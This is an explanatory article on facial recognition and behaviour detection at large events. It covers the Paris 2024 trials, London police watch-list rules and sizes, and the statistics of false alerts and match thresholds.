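# Facial recognition and behaviour detection at mass events

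## Basic terms and a short history

Police forces, transport companies and event organisers use software to analyse video of large gatherings such as Olympic Games, World Cups, festivals, state ceremonies, summits and protests. Facial recognition software measures a face in an image and compares it with stored faces. Behaviour detection software flags a defined event, such as a person entering a closed area or a crowd growing too dense, without identifying anyone. The immediate purpose is usually just to show someone in a control room which of many screens to check. But the software has to process everyone who passes the camera to find a few people, and most civil-liberties objections stem from this.

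### Equipment and operators

Most of the hardware is ordinary closed-circuit television. France appointed a committee to evaluate the software it tested around the Paris 2024 Olympics. The committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), describes three layers: cameras that supply the video, servers that store it and run the management software, and workstations where operators watch it. The analysis software runs either inside the camera or on a server that receives its video.

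Who operates these systems depends largely on who is in charge of the site. In the French trial, the operators were the Paris police headquarters (the préfecture de police), the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP, and the town of Cannes. The police ran the software on up to about 190 cameras at once, SNCF and RATP on up to 300 each, and Cannes on 17. Wintics supplied the software to the three Paris operators, and its competitor Videtics supplied Cannes.

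SNCF used the cameras already installed in its stations. The police mounted portable ones on roofs and balconies and sent the pictures over the 4G phone network, while at the Porte de Versailles exhibition halls they used the site operator's cameras. So one organisation may own the camera, another may supply the software and a third may employ the officer who answers the alert, which matters when someone asks who is responsible for a mistake.

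### The security case

Large events attract attackers because they offer both a crowd and an audience. Palestinian gunmen took Israeli athletes hostage at the 1972 Munich Games, a bomb exploded in Centennial Olympic Park during the 1996 Atlanta Games, and in Nice in 2016 a man drove a lorry into people who had gathered for the Bastille Day fireworks, killing 86. French supporters of behaviour detection cited the Nice attack in particular. In *Algorithmic Surveillance Takes the Stage at the Paris Olympics*, Laanstra-Corn and Sewell (2024) quote Sacha Houlié, who chaired the law commission in the French parliament, as saying, "No one saw the truck arrive on the Promenade des Anglais". Houlié also claimed that software would have recognised the abnormal behaviour and prevented the attack. Software might have raised an alert, since it can flag a vehicle in a forbidden area, but to prevent the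 attack officers would also have had to stop a heavy lorry within minutes.

People can die in a crowd without any attacker, as they did in the crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield in 1989. In France, the trouble around the Champions League final of 28 May 2022 was a near miss, and it prompted the government's delegate for major sporting events and two Senate committees to each recommend a legal basis for software that counts people and detects crowd movements.

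Another argument for automated detection is that there are too few people to watch the cameras. According to the Comité d'évaluation, SNCF has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, and a few dozen video operators. Even if every operator were on shift, each would have to watch a thousand or more cameras. This is probably the strongest argument, since it doesn't depend on guessing whether an attack might have gone differently.

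These arguments don't all support the same tool, though. Comparing faces with a list of suspects helps only when the authorities already suspect someone and have their picture. The Atlanta bomber was not a suspect until well after the Games, and French intelligence services had no file on the Nice attacker. Face comparison also doesn't help with crowd crushes, where there is no culprit to identify.

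### Five functions

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watch-list, a set of face images, while those people are still there. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system raises an alert when the score reaches the match threshold, which the operator sets. In reply to written questions, London's Metropolitan Police confirmed that it used live facial recognition, but not video analytics, at the Coronation of King Charles III in 2023.

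Retrospective facial recognition searches recorded images after an event to find or name a person. The Metropolitan Police compares images from CCTV, mobile phones or members of the public with images of people it has held in custody, and a human reviews any match. The force made almost 5,000 arrests over the London riots of August 2011, about 4,000 of them as a direct result of CCTV evidence. IFSEC Insider's *London Riots* reported that facial recognition accounted for only one arrest.

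In face verification, a person claims an identity, for example by presenting a pass, and the software compares their face with one stored image, so it doesn't need a watch-list. For example, Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen (2025), in *Algorithmic Olympics*, connect the use of facial recognition at the Tokyo 2020 Olympics with access control and rapid identity checks.

Behaviour detection, which French law calls algorithmic processing of video, covers events that an operator can define in advance. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a Paris 2024 venue outside the city, the police pointed cameras at the far bank of the Marne, which was closed to the public, so that the software would alert them if anyone appeared there. The Comité d'évaluation insists that the French software, which flagged situations, performed no "behavioural analysis", by which it means that the software did not identify or categorise individuals.

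Intent screening is any method that claims to infer emotion, deception or hostile purpose from a person's face, body or movements. Russian security staff reportedly used one such system, VibraImage, on visitors to the 2014 Sochi Winter Olympics. Operators can check a behaviour-detection alert about an unattended bag by looking at the screen, but they cannot see hostile intent that way, so they have no quick way to tell a correct intent-screening alert from a false one.

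### Counting correct and false alerts

An alert is a true positive if it is about something real and a false positive if it is not. When the system gives no alert, the result is a true negative if there was nothing to find and a false negative if the system missed something. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people walk past live facial recognition cameras, and 50 of them are on the watch-list.

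| | On the watch-list | Not on the watch-list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 140 |
| No alert | 10 (false negatives) | 99,850 (true negatives) | 99,860 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

In a crowd of 100,000 that includes 50 people on a watch-list, a system might correctly flag 40 of those 50 and wrongly flag 100 other people. The true positive identification rate is the share of people on the watch-list whom the system correctly flags when they pass, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive identification rate is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags, here 100 of 99,950, or about 0.1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here only 40 of 140, or 29%.

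Even with a false positive rate as low as one in a thousand, most of the people officers stop in this example are not on the list, because unlisted people far outnumber listed ones in the crowd. If only five people on the list had turned up, the same system would have produced about four correct alerts and still about 100 false ones, a precision of roughly 4%. Precision at one event is therefore a poor guide to precision at another unless the number of listed people in the crowd was similar. Raising the match threshold reduces false alerts but also makes the system miss more of the people on the list.

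The usual measures for behaviour detection are precision and recall. Recall, the share of real occurrences that the system detects, is harder to establish because somebody has to watch the same video independently and note what the software missed. The Comité d'évaluation found that the French operators rarely had the means to do this.

Alerts can also be correct but useless. Software that detects people in forbidden zones correctly flags a maintenance worker on railway tracks, but the control room has no reason to react. An operationally relevant alert is a correct alert about something that security staff had reason to act on.

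### From Tampa to the 2026 World Cup

In January 2001, police at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, ran live facial recognition on everyone who came through the turnstiles, about 100,000 fans and workers. Trigaux (2001), reporting for a local newspaper, called it the first major sporting event to use the technology. It may have been the first on that scale, but British police were already using facial recognition against football hooligans. *Super Bowl Surveillance* (Woodward 2001), an issue paper for the research institute RAND, mentions this in passing. The Tampa cameras were used covertly and led to no arrests.

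Within days, the Florida branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2001) asked the city for public hearings. It accepted that people expect less privacy in a stadium than at home, but did not think this justified the scan. Woodward replied that a face scan is less intrusive than a metal detector, and that the police had taken a prudent step against terrorism. But he wanted governments to use the technology openly, set clear criteria for placing people on a watch-list and regularly delete old data. Much of the later debate repeats these arguments.

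The security system for the Athens 2004 Olympics is the standard cautionary tale, although it involved none of the five functions. Greece hired a consortium led by the American contractor SAIC to connect thousands of cameras, along with vehicle trackers, airships and emergency-service communications, to a single command system. The 2003 contract was worth $199 million, plus $123 million for ten years of support and radio services. A month before the opening, the government withheld the final instalment because it doubted the system would be ready, AP reported in *Greek authorities delay payment on Olympic security system, citing delivery delays* (2004). Samatas (2007) concludes in *Security and Surveillance in the Athens 2004 Olympics* that it was not ready. The security forces used conventional methods instead, and officials, with the help of the Greek media, kept the failure quiet.

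SAIC disputed this, and one of its executives insisted in AP's *U.S.-Led Security Group Says Still Awaiting Full Payment* that the system had been fully operational during the Games. The contractor's own accounts make that hard to accept in full. Defense Daily's *Greece Accepts SAIC C4I System Developed for 2004 Olympics* reports that the system at first fell short of the requirements, and that SAIC lost $124 million on the revisions and extra work. Greece eventually accepted the system. Washington Technology's *Greece to dish out $52M to SAIC to settle breach of contract charge* reports that in 2013 an arbitrator ordered the country to pay SAIC more than $52 million. That award concerned unpaid bills, so it doesn't establish what worked in August 2004.

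London 2012 often appears in lists of Olympics with facial recognition. The claim seems to go back to forecasts such as iTnews' *Facial recognition used in riots, Olympic Games* (2011), which described the software as "to be deployed" the following year. There is no evidence that anyone then scanned the crowds. When the Games opened, the American privacy group EPIC listed worrying technologies in *London Olympics Underway, Privacy Issues Loom* (2012). The list included body scanners and radio-tagged passes but not face matching, which EPIC would have had every reason to add. Biometric checks at the Olympic Park were used to manage the construction workforce, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric workforce management systems kept Olympics on budget*. Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen date the first security use of facial recognition at an Olympics to Tokyo 2020, which also counts against London,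 though claims of "firsts" in this field deserve some caution. Sochi, held between the two, belongs in the chronology for its intent screening.

Russia used live facial recognition at the 2018 World Cup. The authorities loaded about 50,000 photographs of criminal suspects and blacklisted foreign fans for use at Moscow's Luzhniki Stadium and the nearby fan zone, according to the city's security chief, cited in The Moscow Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Leads to World Cup Arrest* (2018). The state company Rostec later credited the technology with more than 180 detentions. One contractor's system had more than 1,350 video channels, but only nine, at stadium access points, performed facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Details emerge about centralized monitoring system used during World Cup 2018*.

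Biometric Update's *Qatar equips 15,000 cameras with facial recognition for soccer World Cup 2022* gives the often repeated figure for the tournament. AFP's *Qatar's ground control on alert for World Cup disasters*, from the same summer, says the 15,000 cameras were in the eight stadiums and fed a control centre called Aspire, from which the organisers' technicians could also open gates, adjust the air conditioning and see how many people were in each venue. It attributes facial recognition instead to Doha's street cameras, which came under a separate interior ministry command centre.

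By November the reported number of stadium cameras had grown to 22,000. Al Jazeera's *AI at World Cup 2022 to check crowds, control climate* (2022) gave that figure and added that facial recognition would let staff zoom in on each of the 80,000 seats at Lusail Stadium. Cameras can zoom in on a seat without face matching, so it is unclear whether the stadium compared anyone with a watch-list. At most, these reports are evidence of live facial recognition on the streets, and they were all published before the first match. Counting heads is not quite behaviour detection, unless the software raises an alert when the number gets too high.

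France tested only behaviour detection at the Paris 2024 Olympics. A law of May 2023 allowed software to detect eight kinds of situation, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires and abnormal crowd density, but prohibited facial recognition and any other biometric identification. By the end of 2024, operators had tried the software at about 30 events, using about 800 cameras in about 70 places. It was less useful during the Games than at ordinary concerts and matches because the streets were already full of police.

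Surveillance technology at the 2026 World Cup in Canada, Mexico and the United States served several functions, sometimes in the same system. Ranking Digital Rights (2026), which studies technology companies' record on human rights, counted at least 21 firms supplying it. Their products ranged from biometric authentication of fans to cameras for Kansas City buses that combine facial recognition with automated alerts about "safety threats".

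## How a watch-list for an event is drawn up

The people who draw up a watch-list for live facial recognition decide whom the system is used to find, and a bad decision does harm even if the software works perfectly. London's Metropolitan Police is a good example because it publishes its rules and the size of each list.

### Who can be on a police list

The Metropolitan Police's policy dates from September 2024. High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) quoted its criteria in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, when they ruled on a challenge to the policy. The force intended to publish an updated version by March 2026. Its deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), runs to October and still uses the same categories.

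Before it can use live facial recognition at an event, the force needs intelligence of a likely threat to public safety. It may then list:

- people with a conviction or caution under terrorism, explosives or national security laws
- people whom it reasonably suspects of a serious crime, or of a lesser recordable offence that threatens public safety, including a crime they are only about to commit
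- people whom the courts want
- people whom a court order or a transport ban forbids to enter the area, if they could be arrested for being there
- people under other court orders connected with violence, terrorism, weapons or sexual offences, again if a breach would lead to arrest
- offenders whom several agencies jointly supervise to protect the public
- people whom officers want to question under counter-terrorism border powers, if the cameras are somewhere those powers apply.

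Many people who qualify for a watch-list under the London policy are not wanted by the police or the courts. Someone who finished a sentence for a terrorism offence years ago qualifies even if nobody suspects them of anything new. So does someone obeying a sexual harm prevention order, because the police may want to check that they are still complying. *Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide for the public from December 2025, describes a watch-list much more narrowly, as a list of people wanted by the police or the courts.

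Event lists have no separate category for missing people, but the force may add them if it has specific intelligence that they will be in the area. Before the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, The Independent reported that the cameras would be used to look for them. Officers have since said that the force's lists currently contain no missing people, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the force to stop using the technology.

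### Where the photographs come from

Police prefer their own pictures, above all custody images, which they take of people they have arrested. *Watchlist* (2022), national guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, asks forces to choose the most recent suitable picture, record its source and consider whether the person's face has changed since it was taken. If the police have no good picture, they may use one from another public body, a foreign police force, a company or a private individual, provided the officer who authorises the deployment agrees. This rule is broad enough to cover a passport photograph or a picture from social media, although the guidance names neither.

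Watch-list entries can be years old and evidently still produce a match. Brian Sims reported in a security trade magazine that cameras at the 2025 Carnival picked out a man who had been wanted since October 2015. But nobody knows how many people with outdated pictures on the list walked past unnoticed.

The software recognises children under about 13 less reliably than older people and confuses them with one another more often. The College of Policing therefore wants forces to document whether a list includes anyone under 18 or under 13. Garbett cites figures that the Metropolitan Police gave to the journalism unit Liberty Investigates, which show an average of 105 under-18s per list. At least six forces have used the technology to look for children as young as 12, and some kept no record of why those children were listed, according to Liberty's *Facial Recognition*.

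The police may also hold a picture unlawfully. In 2012 the High Court ruled against the way police kept custody images of people who were never convicted. Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* reports that police still hold millions of these images, and that Tony Eastaugh, then the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, warned that forces could still use them for facial recognition. An old arrest without a conviction doesn't by itself put anyone on a watch-list, but it leaves the police with a picture to use if the person later falls into one of the categories.

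### Who approves the list, and how long it is

An officer applies in writing and attaches assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. The authorising officer, normally a superintendent or someone more senior, must refuse if a less intrusive method would achieve the same thing. In an emergency an inspector can approve the deployment, but a superintendent must then decide whether it continues. The Metropolitan Police said in reply to a freedom of information request that, for the 2025 Carnival, the overall commander first approved live facial recognition as one of several tactics, and planning meetings followed.

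The police thus approve watch-lists themselves, and their approval concerns the criteria more than the individual names. The College of Policing wants forces to review the list before each deployment, so that every image meets the tests of necessity and proportionality. But an officer checking a list of 18,500 people for 24 hours without a break would have less than five seconds for each, so in practice the force must be relying on its databases to select the right people.

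When the force began regular use in 2020, it planned lists of up to 2,500 suspects (Thompson, 2020, *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*). Between January and mid-October 2026, all but one of its lists had between 16,834 and 18,800 entries. A longer list gives the software more chances to match a passer-by with the wrong person. A list can also have far more entries than the number of faces scanned. When Millwall played West Ham in September 2026, the system scanned about 7,200 faces and compared them with a list of 18,590.

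### How to get off the list

The police load the watch-list no more than 24 hours before they start using facial recognition at the event, and London's policy requires them to delete it within 24 hours of finishing. But the warrant, court order or suspicion behind an entry stays in police records, so the same person can be put on the next list. This can continue until the underlying reason no longer applies, for example because the person has answered the warrant or the order has expired.

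The force announces most deployments in advance, but its published procedure does not include telling people that they are on the watch-list, so they may not know. Someone who suspects they are listed can ask under data protection law what the police hold about them, but the police normally have a month to reply, and the list no longer exists by then.

People can also ask the police to delete their photograph. *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* (2026), a British solicitor's guide, explains that if police arrest someone for a minor offence and no conviction follows, they must by law destroy the person's DNA profile and fingerprints. No equivalent law covers photographs, which police can potentially keep indefinitely, so the person has to apply to have them deleted. Of 896,209 people arrested in 2015–16, only 1,003 asked the police to delete their records, and the police agreed in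 233 cases, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner criticizes plans for custody images database*. These figures are a decade old, and people may have become more likely to apply as they learned what police now do with the pictures.

### Banned fans, accredited staff and unwelcome lawyers

In England and Wales a court issues football banning orders, so a fan who is on a police watch-list because of one has had a hearing. The Danish club Brøndby IF compiles its own list of people it has banned for breaking its rules. In 2019 Denmark's data protection authority allowed the club to scan the crowd outside its stadium for them. The list contained only dozens of people, compared with a typical crowd of about 14,000. The authority accepted that keeping them out served a substantial public interest and required the club, among other conditions, to inform spectators and secure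 the data. The system discards the faces of people who are not on the list.

Other clubs have had less success with regulators. Privacy International's *Moving Goalposts* describes biometric trials at Valencia, Osasuna and Metz, some to control access and some to spot banned supporters. The Spanish and French authorities objected to the trials, partly because less intrusive methods such as digital tickets were available. Digital tickets work well for admission, but a banned fan can still get in with a friend's, so the argument is weaker against a system like Brøndby's.

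France screened people for the Paris 2024 Olympics by name, without cameras. An interior ministry service checked athletes, coaches, journalists, volunteers, security guards and others who needed accreditation against police and intelligence files. Shortly before the opening, the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, said that the service had checked about a million people and the state had excluded more than 4,000, or roughly 0.4%. Several hundred of those excluded were suspected of acting for foreign powers. Others appeared in files on Islamist radicalisation or on the political far left and far right. Unlike people on a watch-list, those excluded learned of the decision before they reached a venue and could appeal to an administrative court, but they could still lose work because of an intelligence file they had never seen.

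A private owner can exclude people for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. In 2022 the company that runs Madison Square Garden and Radio City Music Hall in New York barred all lawyers from firms that were suing it, whether or not they worked on the case, until the litigation ended. It could take their pictures from the firms' websites. In the best-known case, a mother accompanying a Girl Scout troop to Radio City was turned away at the door because of her employer. According to Privacy International, such exclusions come without prior notice or a clear way to challenge them. The company maintained that it had written to the firms, but it would have been better to tell the lawyers directly.

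The policy was still causing protests four years later. ABC7 New York's *Rally held outside Madison Square Garden over use of face recognition technology* (2026) covers a protest on 14 August in support of a city council bill to ban biometric data collection in shops, restaurants and entertainment venues. Small businesses have opposed the bill because they consider the technology useful against crime. The campaigners argued that the Garden had switched off its cameras for Taylor Swift's wedding and so could not really need them for security. This isn't very convincing, because a wedding is limited to people on a guest list. The company replied that people had always recognised each other's faces and "we just do it electronically", but a guard could not memorise the faces of the staff of dozens of law firms.

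In Japan, East Japan Railway introduced facial recognition in July 2021 as part of its security measures for the Tokyo Games. That September the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that the system was meant to detect wanted suspects, people behaving suspiciously, and former prisoners and parolees who had committed serious crimes involving the railway or its passengers. After the report the company dropped former prisoners from its criteria, saying there was no social consensus for including them. It had announced the cameras but had not said it would use them to look for former prisoners. Public discussion of that use might have settled the matter beforehand, but it began only after the newspaper's report.

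### People who are neither wanted nor banned

British guidance from the College of Policing goes further still, allowing police to list victims, possible witnesses and close associates of wanted people. One of its examples is a bystander seen on CCTV near a gang stabbing, in footage that doesn't show the attackers' faces. Another is a close associate who supports someone wanted for a serious sexual assault while they hide from the police, and calls them from public phone boxes. The College says such entries should be exceptional, and acknowledges that a witness may have chosen not to come forward. London's narrower rules for events have no category for witnesses or associates, and allow police to list victims of serious crime and vulnerable people only on the basis of specific intelligence.

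People with mental illnesses can also end up on a list. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* mentions "fixated threat individuals" as people whom police may want to keep out of an area. These people have an obsessive interest in a public figure, and many are mentally ill. The privacy group Big Brother Watch reported that the Metropolitan Police looked for such people at the Remembrance Sunday ceremony in 2017, although they were not wanted for any crime. A person who has repeatedly tried to approach the royal family is a more plausible danger at that ceremony than most people with an outstanding warrant, and an officer who recognises them can simply keep an eye on them. But putting them on a list makes a health problem a reason for police attention, and the person may not know this has happened.

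London's watch-list categories do not include known protesters either. The clause most likely to allow their inclusion covers people who are "about to commit" an offence, because the police could apply it to an activist they expect to disrupt an event. The offence would have to be of a type that threatens public safety, and the officers would need reasonable grounds, but they would judge both points themselves.

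Police usually reply that a watch-list is temporary and made for one deployment. In June 2026 Computer Weekly, following the force's policy, described the London list as "bespoke" and "intelligence-led", created less than 24 hours before a deployment and deleted immediately afterwards. The force's own figures can be used to check whether the lists are bespoke, because a list made for a football match should differ from one made for a shopping street.

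| Event deployment in 2026 | Entries on the event list | Entries on the last ordinary list before it |
|---|---|---|
| Haringey, 22 February | 17,232 | 17,265 |
| King's Cross, 16 May | 17,314 | 17,550 |
| West London, 30 August (Carnival weekend) | 18,749 | 18,529 |
| Arsenal v Chelsea, 6 September | 18,500 | 18,519 |
| Millwall v West Ham, 19 September | 18,590 | 18,462 |

The event lists differ in size from the ordinary ones by less than 1.5%. Two lists of the same length could contain different people, but this is unlikely to have happened every time. Garbett's explanation, that the force keeps a base list and adds to it, is much more likely. The policy also supports this, since people wanted by the courts and suspects in serious crimes qualify for both kinds of list wherever in London the cameras are. So although the force may well compile a new list each time, little of it is specific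 to the event.

There is no evidence that the force fails to delete its watch-lists, but deletion also prevents anyone from checking them later. After deployments in Westminster in November 2023 and Chinatown in January 2024, someone asked how many people on each list were children, how many were wanted for arrest and which categories the rest belonged to. Both times, the force replied that it had deleted the list and held no such information, and that it could have withheld the information anyway. It had published only the total number of entries. The force could keep a count for each category without keeping names or faces, which would let outsiders see how many listed people were neither wanted nor banned.

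Big Brother Watch told BBC News, in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, according to the annual report the force published in October 2025. This figure covers only alerts, so it doesn't give the make-up of the whole watch-list, but it does confirm that people not wanted for arrest are more than a rare exception.

### When the face is right and the entry is wrong

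In February 2024 the London system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, to his brother, who was on the watch-list. Thompson showed the officers a picture of his passport, which confirmed that he was someone else. If the software instead correctly recognised a woman whose warrant a court had withdrawn the week before, her passport would only confirm the match. To clear herself, she would have to show that the warrant no longer existed, which is much harder to do in the street.

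London's policy offers some protection, since officers should not arrest someone on the basis of an alert alone and should normally make further enquiries first. Checking the Police National Computer will reveal a mistake if the watch-list is out of date, but not if the national record contains the same mistake.

Accuracy statistics don't capture mistakes in who is put on a watch-list, because a correct match with someone who should not be on it still counts as a true positive. Garbett reports that in 2025 the London force stopped 925 people after alerts and took no further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. The police probably stopped some of the 925 to check that they were obeying a court order, and found that they were. The figures don't separate these people from those whom the police should never have listed.

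Private lists carry a greater risk, because a guard at a shop or stadium door usually has no second record to consult. By 2026 Big Brother Watch had heard from 21 people who said British shops had wrongly put them on a list or matched them with someone else on it, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. A former guard at a shop that used Facewatch, a company that supplies such systems, said staff could add people out of malice and that he knew of 10 to 15 cases. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner and now a director of Facewatch, replied that the system has strict rules and safeguards against misuse, and that retailers' staff follow their own procedures when deciding how to respond to an alert. A customer's complaint can therefore involve both the company that runs the list and the retailer that acted on it.

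## How cameras match faces to a watch-list

After the police load a watch-list, the software converts each photograph on it into a set of numbers. It does the same for each face that passes the camera and measures how similar those numbers are to the ones from the watch-list. It has only a few seconds to do this, because an alert is useless once the person has disappeared into the crowd.

### From a face to an alert

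The software first searches each frame of video for faces and drops those that are too small, too unclear or turned too far from the camera. The Metropolitan Police uses NEC's NeoFace software. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested it for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. In the London video used in the test, a face needed at least 60 pixels between the eyes to count.

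Next, the software aligns the face by locating the eyes and other landmarks, then rotating and resizing it so that these landmarks sit in standard positions. Otherwise a tilted head could look like a different face.

A neural network turns the aligned face into a template, usually a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers train it on many pictures of each person until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. No single number in the template corresponds to a simple feature such as the width of the nose.

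The software then compares this template with every template on the watch-list. A common way to score two templates, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is close to 1 if two templates are nearly identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppliers often rescale it, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean a 60% chance that two pictures show the same person, and scores from different products are not comparable. Essex Police, which uses software from the Israeli company Corsight, once said it would set its threshold at "0.6 or above" to get equal false alert rates across groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the NPL's test of NeoFace, a different product.

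Finally, the system takes the highest score. If that score reaches the match threshold, officers see both pictures and decide what to do. If it doesn't, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's biometric data and blurs the face on the officers' screens, as Holgate and Farbey describe.

Close relatives are a special problem because only the best match counts. Mansfield's test subjects included identical twins. Their photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, above any threshold the British police use. Both twins were on the test list, so the correct picture always scored higher and the system never confused them. If only one had been on it, the other would probably have set off an alert. A pair of fraternal twins scored no higher than strangers usually do. Shaun Thompson and his brother, whom the London system mistook him for, evidently scored somewhere between the two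 pairs of twins.

### What a crowd does to the pictures

Mansfield sent 405 people, most of them from acting agencies, past the cameras at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. They walked among ordinary shoppers, about 4,000 times in all, and the NPL later ran the video through the software. At a threshold of 0.60, the software found 91% of them when no more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the cameras, but only 85% when the street was busier.

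The system was most likely to miss short people. On the most crowded day, it found 91% of test subjects taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. The problem is likely to be worse at a festival entrance or outside a stadium, where far more than 70 people a minute may walk towards a camera. Mounting the camera higher gives it a clearer view over the crowd, but it then captures faces from a steeper angle, which makes them harder to match.

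A crowd also gives the software more faces to process. To keep up with live video, it may have to skip frames or faces, and one of those could contain the only clear view of somebody on the list. Operators can relax the detection settings so that the software accepts faces that are less clear. When Mansfield did this for the London video, the share of listed people found across all five deployments rose from 85% to 89%. But the poorer pictures also produced more false matches, raising the false positive identification rate from 0.25% to 0.30% on a very long test list.

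In Cardiff the temperature reached 33 °C and the cameras failed. The police replaced them with a single camera and had no time to set it up properly. Faces in its video were smaller and turned further from the camera, and the system found far fewer of the test subjects until the NPL changed the settings and ran the video again. At a real event, the people the system missed would have left before the second run.

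There is much less evidence about hats, rain and darkness. Some test subjects wore sunhats and sunglasses, like the shoppers around them, but Mansfield did not report separate results for them. In still photographs of the same people, reflections in glasses and shadows over the eyes lowered the scores of correct matches. He left out pictures of people in face masks, and all five days were bright and sunny. Hoods and umbrellas hide faces in the rain, and after dark a camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs anyone who is moving. Many concerts and matches take place in the evening, so the shortage of evidence about darkness is a large gap.

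### How the length of the list affects false alerts

Suppose the software has a probability f of wrongly matching a passer-by with any one picture on the watch-list. The chance of avoiding a false match with that picture is 1 − f, and the chance of avoiding one with all N pictures is (1 − f)^N. The false positive identification rate, F, is therefore:

F = 1 − (1 − f)^N, or approximately N × f when the result is small

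A watch-list ten times longer produces about ten times as many false alerts. The true positive identification rate hardly changes, because adding strangers to the list doesn't make a listed person look less like their own photograph. The list's length, N, is the number of pictures on it, which can exceed the number of people because police sometimes include several pictures of one person.

Mansfield's best-known result, one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with a list of 10,000, assumes that false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list. He tested a list of about 178,000 custody images, because a list of ordinary length would have produced too few errors to study. There were 12 false alerts in about 4,000 passes, or 0.30%. Dividing by 17.8 gives 0.017% for a list of 10,000, which implies that f, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is about one in 60 million. A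 list of 1,000 would produce one false alert per 60,000 passers-by. London's 2026 lists of around 18,500 entries would produce about one per 3,200 at the same threshold.

Some passers-by are more likely than others to resemble somebody on the list, but the formula treats them all the same. Seven of the 405 test subjects accounted for all 12 false alerts. The average is still useful for planning, but a few people could set off false alerts at one event after another, while most never would.

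### How many alerts are correct

To calculate precision for a particular event, let T be the true positive identification rate, M the size of the crowd and L the number of listed people in it:

precision = (T × L) / (T × L + F × (M − L))

With Mansfield's figures, the system finds 89% of the listed people who pass. In a crowd of 100,000 the results are as follows.

| Pictures on the list | Listed people present | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
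|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 16.7 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 17.8 | 1.7 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 35% |

As in the earlier example, precision falls steeply when few listed people turn up. Shortening the list improves precision only if the police remove the people who are least likely to attend. If they delete nine tenths of the entries at random, they should expect two listed people in the crowd instead of 20. Correct and false alerts then fall by the same proportion, and precision stays at 52%. The police therefore have a practical reason, as well as a civil-liberties one, to draw up a separate list for each event.

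The same arithmetic explains the argument about the London trials. In 2019 University of Essex researchers found that only eight of 42 matches in six trials were correct, as Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. Mansfield puts the false positive identification rate of the software used then at about 0.1%. Critics could therefore say that 81% of matches were wrong while the police said the system made one mistake per thousand faces, and both were roughly right.

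When the NPL's later figures came out, Big Brother Watch said that one wrongly flagged person in 6,000 was "nothing to boast about", according to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*. Checking 17 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000 is not much work for the police, and officers can dismiss some of them by looking at the pictures. Each person they do stop may have an experience like Thompson's. A false alert can also harm the person on the watch-list if the police record them as having been somewhere they were not.

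### Why the recommended threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.64

In 2023 Mansfield recommended a NeoFace threshold of 0.60 or above. Below that, false alerts became more common and disproportionately affected Black people. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 people the system wrongly flagged were Black, although Black test subjects made up 29% of the passes. At 0.60 there were too few false alerts to show a significant difference between groups. At 0.64 there were none.

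The NPL has since recommended 0.64, and the Home Office has adopted it, Biometric Update reports. The Metropolitan Police switched to 0.64 in July 2024, and South Wales Police, which had usually used 0.62, now uses it too. The most likely reason is that 0.64 was the lowest setting Mansfield tested at which nobody from any group set off a false alert, so there was no difference between groups to measure. A higher threshold also offsets the growth of London's lists, all of which had fewer than 10,000 entries before the 2023 report.

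False alerts could still occur, even though there were none in 4,000 passes. For a list of 10,000 at this threshold, Mansfield estimates a rate below 0.004%, or fewer than four false alerts in a crowd of 100,000. The rate in real use appears even lower. The London system scanned more than three million faces in 2025 and produced 12 false alerts, according to a London Assembly motion.

But with the original detection settings, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 also cuts the share of listed people found from 85% to 79%. The often quoted 89% comes from the relaxed settings at 0.60, and Mansfield gives no figure for those settings at 0.64. If they add the same four percentage points there, the share would be about 83%. The government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* nevertheless gave the public the 89% figure in December 2025, under the heading of the settings that police use.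 The guide also said that performance did not differ significantly by age, but Mansfield found that at 0.60 the system recognised 84% of people aged 20 or under and 93% of those over 42, both statistically significant differences from the other test subjects.

In a crowd of 100,000 with 20 listed people, a system set to the higher threshold would find about 16 of them instead of 18, but it would raise at most about four false alerts instead of 17. That is a worthwhile trade-off for most events.

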